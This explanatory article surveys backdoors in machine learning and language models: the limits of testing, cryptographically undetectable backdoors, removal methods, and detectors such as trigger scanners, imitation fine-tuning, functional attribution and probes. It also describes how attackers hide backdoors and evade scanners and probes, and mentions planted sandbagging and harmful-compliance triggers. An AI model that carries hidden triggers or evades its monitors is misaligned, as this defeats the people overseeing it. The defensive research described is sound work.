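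## Why testing outputs cannot prove a model clean

A tester can find a planted falsehood about a drug by asking the model about that drug. To find a backdoor this way, the tester has to put the trigger in a prompt, usually without knowing what it is.

Tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, and an attacker can choose a trigger so rare that the sample almost certainly doesn't contain it. The backdoored model then passes just as a clean one would, so passing does not show that a model has no backdoor.

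*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this would miss wrong decisions on unusual ones. The company could secretly sell applicants advice on which digits in their applications to change so that the model approves their loans.

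Suppose a random test input activates the backdoor with probability p. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, a million tests have a 37% chance of missing the backdoor. The tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding it, or about six million if the trigger produces the payload only half the time. The tester also has to recognise the payload, which is harder for a subtle security hole than for gibberish.

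Triggers can be much rarer than one in a million. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible strings of five tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 10 billion years. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 such strings, but covering every string at a million prompts per second would still take about 10 million years.

If n tests find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of an input triggering the hidden behavior is below about 3/n, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests. But this limit applies only to inputs like those tested. If the trigger is a machine's name, it may appear in only one test prompt in a billion but in every session at the company that owns the machine.

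Testing works much better when the tester can guess what kind of trigger to look for. Trying every date in the next ten years takes about 3,650 prompts. A company can also test a model with the names of its own machines, which an outside tester wouldn't know. Combinations are harder to cover, since a list of a million names contains about 500 billion pairs.

### A digital signature as a trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no feasible amount of testing would find, even with much more computing power.

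In the first, simpler design, the attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The bit determines whether the count of non-negative numbers in that group must be odd or even, and the model checks each group. A random input passes all n checks with probability 1/2ⁿ, about one in 10³⁰ for 100 groups. The attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. However, someone who saw enough inputs altered this way could work out how to make more.

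A *digital signature* prevents this. The attacker creates a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many others.

The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message w, one bit as the attacker's chosen answer y, and the rest as a possible signature σ. Its output is

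(−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of w and y

the clean model's output otherwise

To get a loan approved, the attacker sets y, signs the application and hides the signature in details nobody looks at closely, such as the last digits of the amount. The model contains only the public key, so extracting it would not help anyone make a trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. Someone with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor.

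A tester with black-box access cannot detect the signature backdoor, because finding an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this unproven assumption.

An inspector who can see the network's weights still could not produce a trigger, but might notice that part of the network checks signatures. Further training probably wouldn't remove that part. Its output is the same for every input without a valid signature, so small changes to its weights don't affect the training error, and training would tend to leave them unchanged.

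*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version of the attack for image classification. It was effective, but checking the signatures required a lot of computation.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that are undetectable with white-box access, but only in much simpler models. One kind, called a *random Fourier features* model, has a layer of random numbers that training never changes. Each feature in that layer has a random vector g and a random number b, and turns an input x into

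cos(2π(g·x + b))

Training determines only how much weight each feature gets. The model then answers yes or no according to the sign of the weighted sum.

The attacker chooses a secret vector k and picks each g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then gives

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ cos(2π(g·x + b) + π) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

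Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can tell the altered vectors from ordinary random ones, even with the weights and the training data. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. The team also built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

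The attacker changes only the random numbers, so the bank could verify that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model. The bank would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get k. More seriously, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without k can efficiently find changes to inputs that work even better than the attacker's. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the attacker little that others couldn't get for themselves.

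This kind of backdoor is not difficult to build, though. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one with two ordinary Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but those tests cannot confirm that every efficient algorithm would fail to find one. That claim depends on the lattice assumption. By default, the team also used an approximation of the distribution that the proof covers.

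Three papers from 2026 extend the white-box results to deeper networks, with different limitations. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) altered trained image classifiers and hid the change under random noise. They proved that distinguishing the result from a clean classifier with similar noise is at least as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible to solve. But people don't normally add such noise to a finished model. A buyer with the original file would see that the weights had changed, and one who knew the original's accuracy might notice that it had dropped by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points.

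Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, make a similar criticism of that comparison. Their attack strengthens a direction that an image classifier already uses to separate two classes, so it adds less that is foreign to the model. They conjecture that the attack is undetectable but haven't proved it, and they assume that the defender has no clean model to compare against.

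Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower class of networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether such a network has a backdoor. The result requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input heavily, later layers that do not magnify or shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor is also more limited. It lets the attacker change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could hide something from a detector but does not let the attacker choose the output.

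### Do the theorems apply to language models?

The black-box theorem covers models that return a label or a number, but the same design would plausibly work for a language model. A company that rents out a model could run a signature checker alongside it and return the attacker's text whenever a prompt contained a valid signature. Customers could not detect this by sending prompts. The theorem doesn't show that anyone has done this, or that an attacker could do it by poisoning training data.

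The white-box theorems for random features are further from today's language models, which have many layers of trained weights, so the proofs do not automatically cover a downloaded checkpoint.

Other researchers have tried to close this gap. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in 2024. No efficient search can find the trigger even with the weights, but an inspector might still see that the model contains a backdoor. Also in 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues planted white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the Kalavasis method is far from practical, and even models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

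Nobody has proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from everyone who inspects its weights, but existing inspection methods might still miss one.

### Triggers that tolerate mistakes

The sampling argument assumes that the model responds only to the exact trigger. Real backdoors may be less precise, since training often teaches a model to respond to similar inputs too. The more inputs a backdoor responds to, the more likely a tester is to find one. The table assumes a trigger of five different tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and random test strings of five tokens.

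| Tokens that must be in the right position | Share of strings that activate the backdoor | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 in 3 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ |
| Any four | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Any three | 1 in 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Any two | 1 in 250 million | 750 million |
| Any one | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Random testing is practical only when the backdoor is very imprecise. A tester who can measure near-misses can search more efficiently. Suppose each correct token makes the payload slightly more likely, and the tester knows what payload to look for and can see the model's probabilities. The tester could then find a five-token trigger one token at a time, trying at most 50,000 tokens for each position, or 250,000 tests in total. This doesn't work if the trigger is a digital signature, because a signature with one wrong bit fails just as a random one does.

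Some published backdoors activate on many inputs that lack the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) retested three attacks on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The payload appeared on 12% of non-trigger inputs when the trigger was a sentence structure, 18% when it was a writing style and 9% when it was a statistical pattern of words. At the 9% rate, the chance that fifty tests without the trigger would all miss the backdoor is less than 1%.

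These figures cover non-trigger inputs in general and don't measure near-misses separately. The payload was also a fixed hostile sentence that any tester would recognise. Some backdoors are more precise, such as the Lazarus edit of Nvidia's model, which had no false triggers in testing.

Kaneko also proved that an attacker cannot install a cryptographic trigger by poisoning labels alone. Training on poisoned examples teaches the model a rule for recognising the trigger. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail as well.

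Kaneko tested this with triggers made of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models did no better than chance.

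The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which a tester lacks. Kaneko tried to get them by running a program that searches a compromised model for likely triggers. When a trigger required up to eight separate strings, the program supplied good enough examples, although the defender often needed more of them. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

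### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. One method, *smoothing*, adds different random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input and the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and too much noise makes ordinary answers worse.

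*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to avoid querying the model anywhere near the suspicious input. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding whole numbers, which wraps around at a fixed limit as a clock does, is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

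(x + u) + (y − u)

This takes three calculations, and all three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the process with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct after enough repetitions. The user never has to ask for x + y directly or find out which inputs are faulty.

The same approach works for a model that predicts a number, if the true values lie close to a straight line. Suppose a defender wants the value at a suspicious input and queries the model at two other points on a line through it, 4 and 5 units away in the same direction. The model returns 18 and 20. The value rises by 2 per unit of distance, so it should be 10 at the suspicious input. A backdoor that makes the model return 50 there has no effect, because the defender never queries the model at that input. The defender repeats this along other lines and takes the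 median result, in case a few of the other points are also corrupted.

The method can magnify ordinary errors. If the model's answers at the two points can each be wrong by 0.1, the estimate of 10 can be wrong by 0.9. In the basic method, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of input variables. A later section of the paper shows how to reduce this growth somewhat, provided the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

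The defender doesn't need the weights and doesn't have to trust the model's supplier. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample. The defender must also know something about the correct answers. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and yes-or-no answers that depend on a fairly simple combination of the inputs, as in a shallow decision tree. They also assume particular distributions of inputs, such as a uniform one.

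Nobody has shown that a language model's tasks meet these conditions. For example, a defender can't work out the correct repair for one program by interpolating between the repairs for two unrelated programs. The result shows that removal can be possible when detection isn't, but it doesn't give defenders a way to clean a chatbot.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender can also try to recognise the trigger when the attacker sends it. The defender then only has to judge each input as it arrives, rather than search all possible inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible for models that give yes-or-no answers.

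Backdoor detection can be described as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an original model and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker makes a second model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender, who can read the weights, receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to decide which.

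With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class includes a model for each possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to d × ε. If d is 1,000, for example, a backdoor that changes one answer in a billion is much easier to catch than one that changes one in 2,000.

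A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing, but it is easier to defend against once the defender has the suspicious input. The defender can then use the model's other answers to predict the correct one. To do this, the defender collects several small samples of the model's answers, trains a new model on each, and has the new models vote on the input. If ε is small, most samples contain no corrupted answers, so the vote usually matches the original, uncorrupted model. If the vote disagrees with the delivered model, the defender has a reason to reject the input.

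A defender with limited computing power can do this for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For some classes, such as decision trees, there is an even faster method. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a trillion will reach a given answer that comes after 40 different questions, so the defender can reject any input that takes an unusually long path through the tree.

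Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for every logic circuit of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two that do the same thing. Neural networks can perform the same calculations as these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every neural network. Ordinary training may still produce networks that are easier to defend than the specially built ones in the proof.

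The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker chose it, the defender might have no way to tell which of the two models was the original. Real attackers choose their triggers, and they can choose a company name or a date because it looks ordinary.

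## Detectors that look inside the model

The proofs that a backdoor can escape every efficient inspector apply to networks built specifically to hide one. Planting a backdoor through ordinary training is cruder and may leave marks that a defender with white-box access can find. White-box access means having the model's files, which lets the defender read the weights, record the internal vectors while the model processes a prompt, see the probability of every possible next token, and train modified copies.

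Some detectors examine a model before anyone installs it, when the trigger could be anything. Others run alongside the model and check each input, so they only have to recognise the trigger when it appears.

| Method | What it examines | What the defender needs besides the weights | What it assumes the attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised triggers | A model before use | A test for the suspected kind of harm | Trained the model on repetitive examples, which it memorised |
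| Training an imitation of the model | A model before use | A clean model and ordinary prompts | Chose a trigger with a meaning, so related prompts look odd too |
| Functional attribution | Each input during use | Ordinary examples known to be safe | Put the backdoor in weights that ordinary inputs hardly use |
| Probes on internal activity | Each input during use | Pairs of contrasting texts | Did not train the model to hide the signs |
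| AI agents that read the weights | A model before use | A capable agent | Changed a few weights by a large amount |

None of these methods needs an example of the trigger, although some related ones do.

### Getting a model to recite its poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that relies on language models memorising some of their training text. The team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, probably because the poisoned ones all repeat the same trigger.

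The scanner first extracts this text. A chat model's input contains a marker that shows where the user's message begins, and the model saw that marker before every user message in its fine-tuning data. If the scanner ends the input at the marker, the model writes a user's message itself, often one it has memorised. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the software chooses tokens. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

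Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. Biologists use the same technique, *motif discovery*, to find patterns in DNA. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the third step.

There, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few test questions. It looks for three signs of a trigger. One concerns *attention*, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger has little influence on how the model processes the question, as if the two were separate inputs. The other signs are that the output becomes more predictable and that the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely. For backdoors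 with a fixed output, the score is

score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the average attention from the question to the candidate. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable it is, plus penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. D is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens in the normal answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, D is about −0.06 if each normal token still has a probability of one half, and about −1.3 if each has a probability of one in a million. Lower scores are more suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

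Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. It gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers normally differ, so if a candidate makes the model reply to every question with the same sentence, the similarity between the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises sharply. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

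That test would miss a backdoor that writes insecure code, because the programs would still differ from one another. For this type, the team used a code checker and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of programs with security holes. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the first step, but the last step works only if the defender has a suitable test for the kind of harm involved. A backdoor that adds a command to steal passwords might need a third test.

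### Results on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones

The team backdoored 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed output (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code.

| Model | Payload | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
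| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

In three of the six failures, the search for recurring fragments discarded the trigger. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the payload sentence instead, which the model had also memorised. In one of the successes, the scanner flagged a Phi-4-mini model because of a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. The verdict was correct, but staff who then searched their files for that fragment would not have been looking for the real trigger.

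The scanner can sometimes work without the exact trigger, because many of these backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model, one token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

The 88% figure comes from tests of a single backdoor, planted in 41 models with the same trigger and payload. The models differed only in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which must have made it easy to memorise. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, and an attacker who slipped a few hundred documents into a pre-training dataset would probably leave a fainter trace.

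The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one candidate came close to the threshold. That candidate, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, made a Llama 2 model give very similar answers to different questions. The team reports this test only for the similarity score, not for the score based on insecure code.

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

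p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

With zero alarms on 13 models, the false positive rate could therefore still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Microsoft describes the rate as low, which may be true, but the sample is too small to establish it. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1%, the scanner would have to scan 299 clean models without raising an alarm.

### One genuine alarm in twelve

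A site that hosts models for download has far more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct. With a false positive rate of 21%, it would raise about 2,100 false alarms.

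The Microsoft scanner makes alarms easier to check because each one comes with a candidate trigger that staff can type in to see how the model responds. They could quickly confirm a backdoor that makes the model answer every question with the same hostile sentence, but an expert would need longer to judge a small rise in insecure code.

The site could also run a second detector on the 109 flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, it would flag about eight backdoored models and one clean one. The errors might not be independent, though, because a clean model that behaves unusually, such as by giving similar answers after a certain phrase, could set off both detectors.

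Passing the scan also makes a model less likely to have a backdoor. The chance falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,200, assuming that every backdoor is of a kind the scanner can find. If the scanner misses half of them entirely and finds 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about one in 1,800.

### Training an imitation to expose the difference

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the assumption that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned data. They backdoored a model using a topic as the trigger instead of a fixed string, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. The scanner can't reconstruct a trigger that the model doesn't reproduce.

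Two differences in training may explain the result. The team's poisoned prompts expressed a topic in many different ways, so there was no fixed string to memorise. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments on fixed outputs.

Their own method, *activation-matched fine-tuning*, needs a second model that the defender trusts, which may come from a different family. The defender runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its internal vectors in each layer at the end of each prompt. The defender then fine-tunes the trusted model to produce the same vectors, by minimising

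(1/N) Σ ‖h(imitation) − h(suspect)‖²

where N is the number of prompts, h is a model's vector, and the sum covers every prompt and layer. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. On new prompts, the defender measures how far the two models still differ:

difference = Σ (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two models' vectors in a layer, and the sum covers all layers. A layer adds 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

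A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the test prompts, but the difference also tends to be large for prompts on related subjects, and a broad set of prompts may well include some of those. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with one subject per group. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers.

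One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter differed by 6.1 standard deviations more than the average group, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series by 2.7. An auditor reading the subjects at the top of the list would have a good chance of guessing the trigger.

The table gives some of the results. The ranking score measures how close the relevant subjects came to the top of the list, counting only the first ten places. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02. The last two columns show how many standard deviations above normal the difference was.

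| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Prompts with the trigger | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 0.74 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to people who say they work for the US government | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes a hostile sentence after a fixed tag | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret string | 0.68 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.83 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
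| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in a DeepSeek model | 0.00 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The large figures for prompts with the trigger show that the hidden behaviour leaves a clear mark, but a real auditor would have only the ranking. Even a clean model has a top ten, and about 26 of its 518 groups fall in the top 5% by definition, so the auditor still has to judge whether the subjects at the top suggest a backdoor. The method does not classify the model as clean or backdoored, so it has no false positive rate that a site could use to plan its work.

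Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't lead an auditor to a meaningless trigger, such as a random string, because there are no prompts about related subjects. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each audit requires a new fine-tuning run.

The team then considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its vectors close to those of the public model. This reduced the difference but damaged the Harry Potter backdoor. In the strongest version, the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts, and the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

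A version with weaker pressure gives some reason for doubt. The backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the first ten would have missed it. That success rate may be enough if the trigger comes up in several sessions. The payload also appeared on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, a drawback that an attacker might accept.

### Searching when the payload is known

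A defender may worry about one particular behaviour, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a defender who knows the behaviour a backdoor produces (its payload) can recover the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models for the test, with 1 to 70 billion weights. The defender has the weights but no training data and no clean model for comparison.

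Three methods used the model's gradients to construct a string that produced the payload. None recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks that would have worked without any backdoor. An auditor therefore can't treat a string that makes a model misbehave as evidence, by itself, that someone tampered with the model.

A simpler method looked much better. The researchers tried about 24,000 candidate triggers on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the payload. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list and placed each candidate where the attacker had put the trigger in training, so the result shows only that a defender could recognise the trigger after trying it. Finding a one-token trigger this way is feasible, since 24,000 candidates already cover much of a typical vocabulary,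 but a list of single tokens would not include a trigger of several words.

Hughes and colleagues also found that some poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general or scored very differently on tests of truthfulness. An auditor could treat either change as a reason to look further, though careless fine-tuning by an honest developer might cause the same changes.

Triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, might be easier to reconstruct from a model's internal vectors. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for a change to those vectors that made the model carry out the known payload, then interpreted the change to infer the trigger's meaning. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

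### Judging each input as it arrives

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector that runs while the model is in use. It makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each one affects the model's error on different inputs. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, a change that raises the error on one tends to raise it on the other. An input containing a backdoor's trigger relies partly on the backdoor's own weights, so its error should move more independently of the error on clean inputs.

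The defender needs a small set of trusted examples on which the model works normally. The score for an input x is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(error on z, error on x)

Nobody knows the correct answer for x, so "error" here means how unlikely the model's original answer is under the changed weights. Suppose four changes to the weights alter the error on a trusted example by +2, −1, +1 and −2. If they alter the error on x by +4, −2, +2 and −4, the correlation is 1. If they alter it by +1, +1, −1 and 0, the correlation is 0, and x looks suspicious.

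Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to sit mostly in weights that barely affect ordinary performance, because otherwise the model would do worse on ordinary tests. Dormant neurons fit that description, so the method might work on an edit like Lazarus, but the experiments predate Lazarus.

The team compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual internal vectors. The table gives the AUROC for each backdoor.

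| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Four detectors of unusual vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.943 to 0.972 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.830 to 0.976 |
| Biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454 to 0.761 |
| Backdoor trained to make triggered vectors look normal | 1.000 | 0.365 to 0.910 |

The third row is probably closest to a realistic targeted attack, because the model has to infer the user's job from ordinary text. Two of the older detectors did little better than guessing there, and one did worse. The last row shows that an attacker can partly hide from detectors that look only at internal vectors. Because that attack targeted those detectors, it doesn't show whether functional attribution would resist an attacker who trained a model specifically to evade it.

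An AUROC near 1 also doesn't determine how many false alarms an operator would get. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate on trusted data, such as 5%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would flag about 50,000 ordinary ones. Each check also takes a lot of compute, because it requires running the model many times and computing gradients. They therefore propose first using a detector that needs less compute, and running theirs only on the inputs it flags. Any triggered input that the first detector misses would then never reach the better one.

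*Probes* are among the cheapest detectors. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, for example by measuring how far they point in a chosen direction:

score = d · h

Here h is the vector for the current prompt, and d is a direction calculated from pairs of contrasting texts. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for *Sleeper Agents* models, using generic pairs that did not contain the trigger. The probes predicted whether a prompt would make the model misbehave, and worked across several base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports their AUROC as above 99%.

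Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods like this require prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender usually doesn't have. This is true of an audit before installation, because a probe has nothing to flag until somebody tries the trigger. But a defender can build the probe without knowing the trigger and leave it running after installation.

The more serious question is whether the same signal exists in other backdoored models. Anthropic says it is an open question whether probes would catch a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the signal might disappear in another model family, or if the attacker trained the backdoor against a known probe. A monitor that looks for harmful requests could also miss them, because adding a trigger to a harmful prompt makes its internal vectors resemble those of harmless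 prompts, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026).

Some methods need examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's vectors into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. In models with 1 and 8 billion weights, these features separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, but switching off certain others suppressed the payload. This could help engineers understand or disable a backdoor once they have found its trigger, but it would not help them find the trigger.

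### AI agents as auditors of weights

When Microsoft publicised Lazarus, it recommended using AI agents to audit model weights. According to ITPro, the company claims that agents built on the most capable models can identify unusual edits. This is plausible for an edit that makes large changes to a few neurons, because ordinary fine-tuning tends to change weights more broadly. An agent can write programs that calculate statistics for every neuron and list the neurons with extreme values. It could then check which token each of those neurons favours and perhaps work out the payload from those tokens.

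Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. If an agent wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, a site with 10,000 models would have about 500 false alarms. If each audit cost $10, scanning the site once would cost $100,000. An agent asked to find a backdoor may also tend to report one. A fair test would therefore include many clean models, some heavily fine-tuned or compressed, and would not tell the agent how many had backdoors.

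Kirkwood also pointed out that catching experimental edits does not show that an auditor would catch an attacker "designing around the scanner". An attacker could spread the work of one edited neuron over several to make each change smaller, and could run the same agents on the edited model, revising it until they found nothing. A site could keep its auditing method secret, but an attacker might still learn about the method from which uploads the site rejected.

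Microsoft's researchers don't claim that such an audit is conclusive. Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that agents can spot these edits if asked to look, but that no scan can prove a model is safe. In his view, reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals.

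## Verifying the running model and deciding when to stop it

Microsoft's researchers advise comparing a model with its original weights, but a company can do this only if it knows which file is the original. That file might contain a backdoor, or the server might be running a different one, and no single tool checks for all three problems.

| Question | Tools | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
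| Is this the file its maker published? | Hashes and signatures | Whether the maker's model was clean |
| Was the maker's model clean? | Comparison with the model it was built from, and detectors | Whether that earlier model was clean, and whether ordinary training planted a backdoor |
| Is this file what now answers? | Attestation by secure hardware, or statistical tests of the answers | Whether the file was safe to run in the first place |

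### Hashes and signatures

If the hash, or fingerprint, of a company's download matches the one the maker published, the company has the published file. With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it too.

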